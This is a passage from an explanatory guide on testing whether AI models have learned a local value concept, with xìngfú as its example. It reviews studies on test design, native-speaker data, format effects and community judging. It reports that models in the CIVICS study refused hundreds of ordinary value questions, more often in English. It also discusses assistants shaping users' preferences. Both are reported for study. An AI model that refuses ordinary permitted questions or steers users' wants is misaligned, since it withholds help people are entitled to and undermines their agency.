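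Adaptive preferences are difficult for all three positions. A relativist has trouble calling the woman's new preference distorted if it fits local ideals. A universalist can point to the opportunity she lacks, but may start to see adaptation in every woman who chooses her family. A proceduralist can ask what she would want under fair conditions, but nobody can observe that. Correcting her preferences for factual mistakes wouldn't be enough, because she may know all the facts.

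Outsiders can also misjudge a compromise. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan discusses veiled women in a Sufi community in Delhi who dislike parts of the practice but value the respect it brings them and know the consequences of refusing. Narayan sees them as bargaining within limits rather than as dupes. People in rich cities also adapt their wishes to limited options, so a designer who suspects only villagers of doing this applies a double standard.

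An assistant can ask the woman once whether she would feel differently if someone else could look after her grandmother, and tell her if the college would let her start a year later. It doesn't need to diagnose her. If she still wants to stay, it should help her do that well.

A further problem is that an assistant can change what people want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference that a system induced is different from helping someone flourish. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that measuring whether preferences are satisfied can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they want. If the assistant praises household peace for five years, more villagers may tell interviewers that they value it, and the developer may take this as proof that the assistant was right. The same could happen if it praised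 independence. Developers should therefore keep the interviews they recorded before the assistant arrived, and compare later answers with those from similar villages that don't use it.

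## Checking that the system has learned the local concept

A model trained on *xìngfú* will probably write about it fluently, but it may have done so before the training too. A designer who wants to know whether it has learned what speakers mean can run four checks in order:

1. Speakers review the written concept.
2. The model applies the concept to new cases.
3. Speakers judge the model's answers and explain why.
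4. The team repeats the checks after people have used the system.

The review of the text comes first because a model can learn a wrong definition perfectly.

### Reviewing the written concept

Speakers have already tested the explication, but developers may have trained the model on a text derived from it, such as a principle or a scoring guide. Reviewers need to see that text in their own language, and they should not have helped write it.

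*Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) proposes that annotators judge whether a value statement is true of their culture, how important the value is there, and whether the statement is specific enough. It helps to ask these questions separately. "People want their families to care about them" is true and important in Chengdu, but it is just as true in Chicago, so it wouldn't help a model tell *xìngfú* from happiness.

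Reviewers can also read unlabeled explications of *xìngfú* and "happiness", both written in Chinese, and say which one fits *xìngfú*. If they can't tell, it is too early to test the model.

### Choosing cases where the concepts diverge

Suppose a local word and its nearest English translation agree on 80 of 100 yes/no test cases. A model that knows only the English concept scores 80%, because it gets those 80 right and the other 20 wrong. A second model could score 84% and still be applying the English concept in most of the cases where the two differ. If it got all 80 shared cases right, it got only 4 of the 20 divergent cases right, or 20%. With so few cases the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 8% to 42%, but even the upper end is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

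The overall score can't show this. A third model could also reach 84% by getting 70 of the shared cases and 14 of the divergent ones right, and it would probably understand the local word much better. The team should therefore report the scores for shared and divergent cases separately and include more divergent cases. With 100 divergent cases, a score of 20% would have an interval of about 13% to 29%. If there are only 20, a model needs at least 15 right before the interval (53% to 89%) excludes guessing. The shared cases are still useful because they help identify a model that has learned to give the opposite of the English answer.

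For *xìngfú*, the cases might look like this:

| Case | Happy? | *Xìngfú*? |
|---|---|---|
| A retired man spends his days as he likes, and his children often visit | Yes | Yes |
| A widow has good health, money and hobbies she loves, but her children never visit | Probably | Doubtful |
| A woman with a broken hip can do little that she wants to, but her daughter comes every day to cook for her | Doubtful | Probably |
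| A man has lost his job and has nobody to turn to | No | No |

These answers are only predictions from Wierzbicka's and Ye's accounts. The team can collect real answers by showing several dozen stories to Chinese speakers and English versions to English speakers, without showing either group an explication. The team keeps the stories on which the two groups' majority answers differ, then confirms the differences with new speakers, because some will have arisen by chance. If the team took the answers from the explication, the test would measure only whether the model agrees with the explication.

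Chinese speakers will disagree about some stories. The team can't meaningfully score a model as right or wrong on these, but it can check whether the model expresses doubt. The level of agreement among speakers also sets a realistic target. If a typical speaker matches the majority on 85% of cases, a model that matches it on 83% is doing about as well as a person.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes AdAEM, a tool that automates a similar search by alternating between generating questions and selecting those that best distinguish models. This is efficient for comparing models, but if every model applies the English concept to *xìngfú*, they will all give the same answers, and the tool will probably discard the questions the designer needs most.

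Test cases can also rely on categories from outside the culture. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) builds dilemmas to test models on Chinese social values. It identifies conflicting values mainly with Schwartz's theory, which opposes values with a personal focus to those with a social focus, and adds some conflicts specific to China. *Xìngfú* fits this opposition badly because it is good for the person who has it but depends on what other people do.

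### Test material from native speakers

Test cases written in English and then translated can lose the difference they are meant to test. In *DaKultur*, Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot (2025) had 63 native speakers of Danish give models tasks that required cultural awareness, and collected 1,038 exchanges. They concluded that automatically translated data are not good enough for training or measuring cultural adaptation. Training on native speakers' data could more than double the share of answers that speakers accepted.

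*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) collects 699 statements in German, Italian, French, English and Turkish on subjects such as immigration, disability rights and surrogacy. For each language, a native or near-native speaker on the team chose statements from existing texts by governments, news agencies, rights groups and other institutions. The statements therefore have authentic wording, which translated questionnaires lack.

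The statements show what institutions say in public, but ordinary speakers may put things differently. Only 33 of them are about surrogacy, and none of those are in German, French or Turkish. Five of the researchers labelled the values in the statements, using categories based largely on international human rights documents. After discussion, the three people who labelled each statement agreed completely on 638 of the 699, or 91%. All five researchers were White and lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, so their agreement doesn't show that people in Turkey would choose the same labels.

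Pistilli and colleagues tested open models from 2024 or earlier, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Yi. In one experiment they asked about each statement in six ways, three positive ("Is the following statement true?") and three negative ("Is the following statement false?"), to offset models' tendency to agree. The most common result was neutral. In another, they asked five chat models for full answers, and the models refused 351 times, with 257 of the refusals coming from Qwen 1.5. The models refused more often when the researchers translated a statement into English, so a team that tests only in English may see caution that speakers of the original language would not.

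The two-way questions are worth copying, but agreeing with a statement is different from understanding the value in it. One German statement is that accessibility is a quality standard for a modern country. A model labelled this false on the grounds that infrastructure, technology and other things matter too. This answer corrects a factual claim and reveals little about how much weight the model gives to accessibility.

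### Testing more than one format

A model may apply a concept when it picks from a list but not when it writes freely. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, looked for such differences by giving GPT-4o 72 two-option survey questions and telling it to answer as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. In one format it only chose an option, in another it gave its reasoning first, and in the third it responded to one of ten situations, such as writing an editorial or speaking on the radio. They collected 100 answers per question and country in each format and compared them with those of real survey respondents.

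| Format | Similarity to survey answers, by country | Answers that fitted neither option |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an option | 0.58 to 0.66 | 0.07% to 1.7% |
| Reason, then choose | 0.63 to 0.71 | 1.0% to 4.7% |
| Respond to a situation | 0.62 to 0.70 | 29% to 40% |

Bravansky and colleagues conclude that a model's cultural alignment depends on how people structure the interaction. Their similarity scores support this only weakly, because the 95% intervals for the three formats overlap within each country. The last column gives much clearer evidence, since GPT-4o often took neither side when it could write freely.

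The researchers left those answers out of the similarity scores, which can change the result substantially. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers fit an option and 42 of those choose A. The published share for A would be 42/60, or 70%. If the other 40 answers were counted, the share could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, depending on how many lean toward A. A thoughtful person might also take neither side, so someone should read these answers before discarding them.

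The study covers only GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But whichever model the team uses, it should test the assistant in ordinary conversation if that is how people will ask it for advice, and use multiple choice only as a quick first check.

### Describing a concept and acting on it

In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) compared what models said about a value with what they did when it was at stake. Between September 2023 and February 2024, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot three direct questions about dignity, such as why Kant thought that using a person as a means violates it. All three answered every question correctly.

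The researchers then made four requests in which a value was at stake but the question was about something else. In one, a wealthy family at a picnic has two servants take turns standing in for a missing canopy pole, and the user asks how often they should swap. ChatGPT and Copilot proposed schedules. Gemini proposed one on one occasion but objected on others. In another request, involving fish that had thawed during a week-long power cut, only Copilot immediately warned the user about cooking it.

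The test is small, and some of its choices are odd. The fish request is mainly about food safety, and another request depended on spotting a statistical trap. The researchers decided that holding up a canopy was an affront to dignity without asking anyone who does such work. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

Later studies compare stated values with choices on a larger scale. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that six models had substantial gaps, which varied with the value, culture and topic. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten frontier models' answers to a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The correlation averaged only 0.32, but it was just 0.41 among 47 people, so a gap doesn't prove that a model lacks a value. Some of the gap probably comes from noise in the questionnaire. The ten models also made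 almost identical choices (correlations of 0.99 to 1.00), so dilemmas like these may not be sensitive enough to show whether one model has learned a local concept that the others lack.

To test whether a model can describe *xìngfú*, the team can ask it to explain the word, choose between rival explications and judge the stories. To test whether it acts on the concept, they make requests in which *xìngfú* matters but the word doesn't appear. For example, a son writes in Chinese that his mother has seemed low since she retired, and asks what he should buy her. In one version he says he sees her every week, and in the other that he hasn't visited for two years. If the model recommends the same massage chair both times, it isn't using the concept, even if it can explain the word well.

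The team should give the same requests to the version of the model from before training. If its answers are just as good, the training did not improve them. The team should also include requests where the concept is irrelevant, because a model that applies it too broadly may lecture a man about his mother when he asks what time the shop closes.

### Looking inside the model

It would be quicker to examine how a model represents the word and skip the conversations. Researchers often compare the lists of numbers that stand for two words in a model by calculating their cosine similarity:

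cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists. The result is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

Khamassi and colleagues used this measure to find the nearest neighbours of several English value words in an OpenAI model that turns text into such lists. The closest to "well-being" were "wellfare", an old spelling of "welfare", at 0.576, then "thrivingness" at 0.574 and "happiness" at 0.554. "Welfare" itself came only seventh. The researchers take such oddities as evidence that models represent values differently from people.

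The results are better evidence that closeness is a poor measure of meaning. "Unfair" was the second-nearest neighbour of "fairness", at 0.697, and "disgrace" was among the 25 nearest to "dignity". Opposites score highly because people use them in similar contexts. So a designer who found *xìngfú* close to "happiness" would learn only that the two words are related, which she already knew. Word lists also leave out the surrounding sentence, which a model's answer depends on.

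In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) work from whole answers. They ask a model many questions meant to bring out its values, then train a second program to find what different sets of its answers have in common. The program gives each model, in each language, a position on a map of values. They trained it on answers from eight models and tested it on versions of Llama 2, ChatGPT, JAIS and Yi that are now old.

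A designer could use such a map to notice if a model's answers in Chinese moved closer to its answers in English after an update. But a position on the map doesn't show which value has changed. A model's answers also share features other than values, such as a habitual style, and it is hard to be sure the program has ignored them.

Orlowski and colleagues argue that the user decides whether an answer makes sense in her culture. If so, even a better map wouldn't be enough to show that the system has learned the local concept, and speakers would need to read its answers.

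### Speakers' judgements and reasons

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied how 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India made such judgements about images. The researchers generated the images from prompts that participants wrote about their own lives and surroundings. Each person commented on their images alone, then joined a four-hour workshop to discuss them. The researchers left "good representation" undefined so that participants could say what it meant.

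The researchers found five kinds of judgement in the comments:

- Incorrectness: an object is wrong, such as a misshapen Lotus Tower, a landmark in Sri Lanka.
- Missingness: something expected is absent. One woman noticed that Sri Lanka, an island, never had beaches.
- Specificity: the image shows a neighbouring group's version, such as a sari from the wrong region.
- Coherence: the parts don't belong together, as when women at a press club, where they would go to protest, wore jewellery as if for a picnic.
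- Connotation: each detail is possible, but the whole implies something objectionable. In the Pakistani images, every man had a beard.

A program can check the shape of a tower, but the other judgements depend on knowing how people live. Participants sometimes struggled to explain these judgements and said only that an image had "a vibe". Discussion helped, and also revealed how little participants knew about other people in their own country. Two participants from northern Pakistan described different ways of celebrating the festival of Nauroz, and a third participant had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi.

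The participants were not typical of their countries, since 30 of the 37 were under 35 and 31 had been to university. The researchers don't name the image model, and they don't establish how well the method would transfer to text. Still, the five categories translate easily into questions about a written answer. In an answer to the widow's question about *xìngfú*, a missing element might be who cooks for her, and a bad connotation might be the suggestion that her children have failed in their duty.

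*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) offers one way to organise the judging. Members of five African communities each rated 40 AI-generated stories about their own community, then met in three focus groups per community. Rating the stories individually first keeps the judgements independent. The focus groups began with stories on which members broadly agreed, to develop a shared vocabulary.

Judges also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. In *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared answers without knowing this, and judged those from models trained on survey-derived data to be more representative of their national values. That is encouraging, but recognising a nation's reputation is easier than judging whether an answer would help a particular person. In the widow's case, it would be better to ask judges whether someone who knows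 her would say this to her.

*Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023) had volunteers rate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately on whether their phrasing sounded native and whether the content was what a native speaker would say. Both models are long out of date, but separate ratings are still useful because fluent Chinese can make an idea from English-speaking culture seem local.

Speakers can't read every answer, so researchers have trained models to imitate their judgements. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) did this for three disability communities, two in Kenya and one in the United States. In each, a community lead rated up to 300 images from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the ratings to train a small model, Phi-4-Multimodal. On new images, its scores correlated with the lead's at 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50 (Kendall's τ, which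 compares rankings), against roughly zero before training. The trained model also did better than the best standard measure in all three communities, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

When one lead rated some images again, the agreement between the two sets of ratings was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect. A model can't reliably predict judgements that vary this much. Relying on one person's ratings also risks teaching the model that person's taste, even though the leads had consulted their communities first. A scorer like this is useful for choosing which answers speakers should read, but it can't replace the speakers.

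### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| An English concept under a local name | The model gets shared cases right and divergent ones wrong, in fluent local language | Score the divergent cases separately, and rate wording and content separately |
| A stereotype | Its answers hardly change when users describe unusual circumstances | Change one personal detail and compare the answers |
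| One subgroup's view | Speakers approve overall, but women, villagers or a minority object | Report judgements by subgroup, with enough people in each |
| A concept frozen in time | Speakers say the answer would have suited their grandparents | Ask people of different ages when someone might have said this |
| Fluent agreement without use | The model explains the word well but gives the same advice as before training | Make paired requests that never mention the word |

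Some of these failures look alike, so the team needs people's reasons as well as their ratings. In Qadri and colleagues' workshops, one Pakistani man thought the images showed the country as it was in the 1970s. Another participant defended the traditional clothes in the images, saying that many women still wear them to the bazaar. The man replied that one image in four could show a modern woman. The images might have been out of date, or they might have shown only one part of society. Newer training data would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

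### Checking again after use

A model can pass every check at launch and fail a year later. The developer may have updated it, users may be asking about things the team didn't foresee, or the meaning of the word may have changed. One Indian participant remembered her mother and grandmother covering their heads, but said that no woman she had seen in a village does so now.

The team can separate some of these causes by keeping the original answers. At each check, a new group of speakers judges the old answers alongside the model's current answers to the same requests, without knowing which are which. If they like the old answers as much as the first group did but dislike the current ones, the model has probably got worse. If they dislike the old answers too, the concept may have changed, or the new group may differ from the first. Inviting some of the original judges back helps the team tell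 which.

The team also needs new cases each time, since developers may have tuned the model on the old ones, or they may be in its training data. Users' complaints are a good source. If several people report that the assistant keeps telling them to ring their mothers, the team can, with their permission, turn those conversations into test cases and ask speakers what the assistant should have said.
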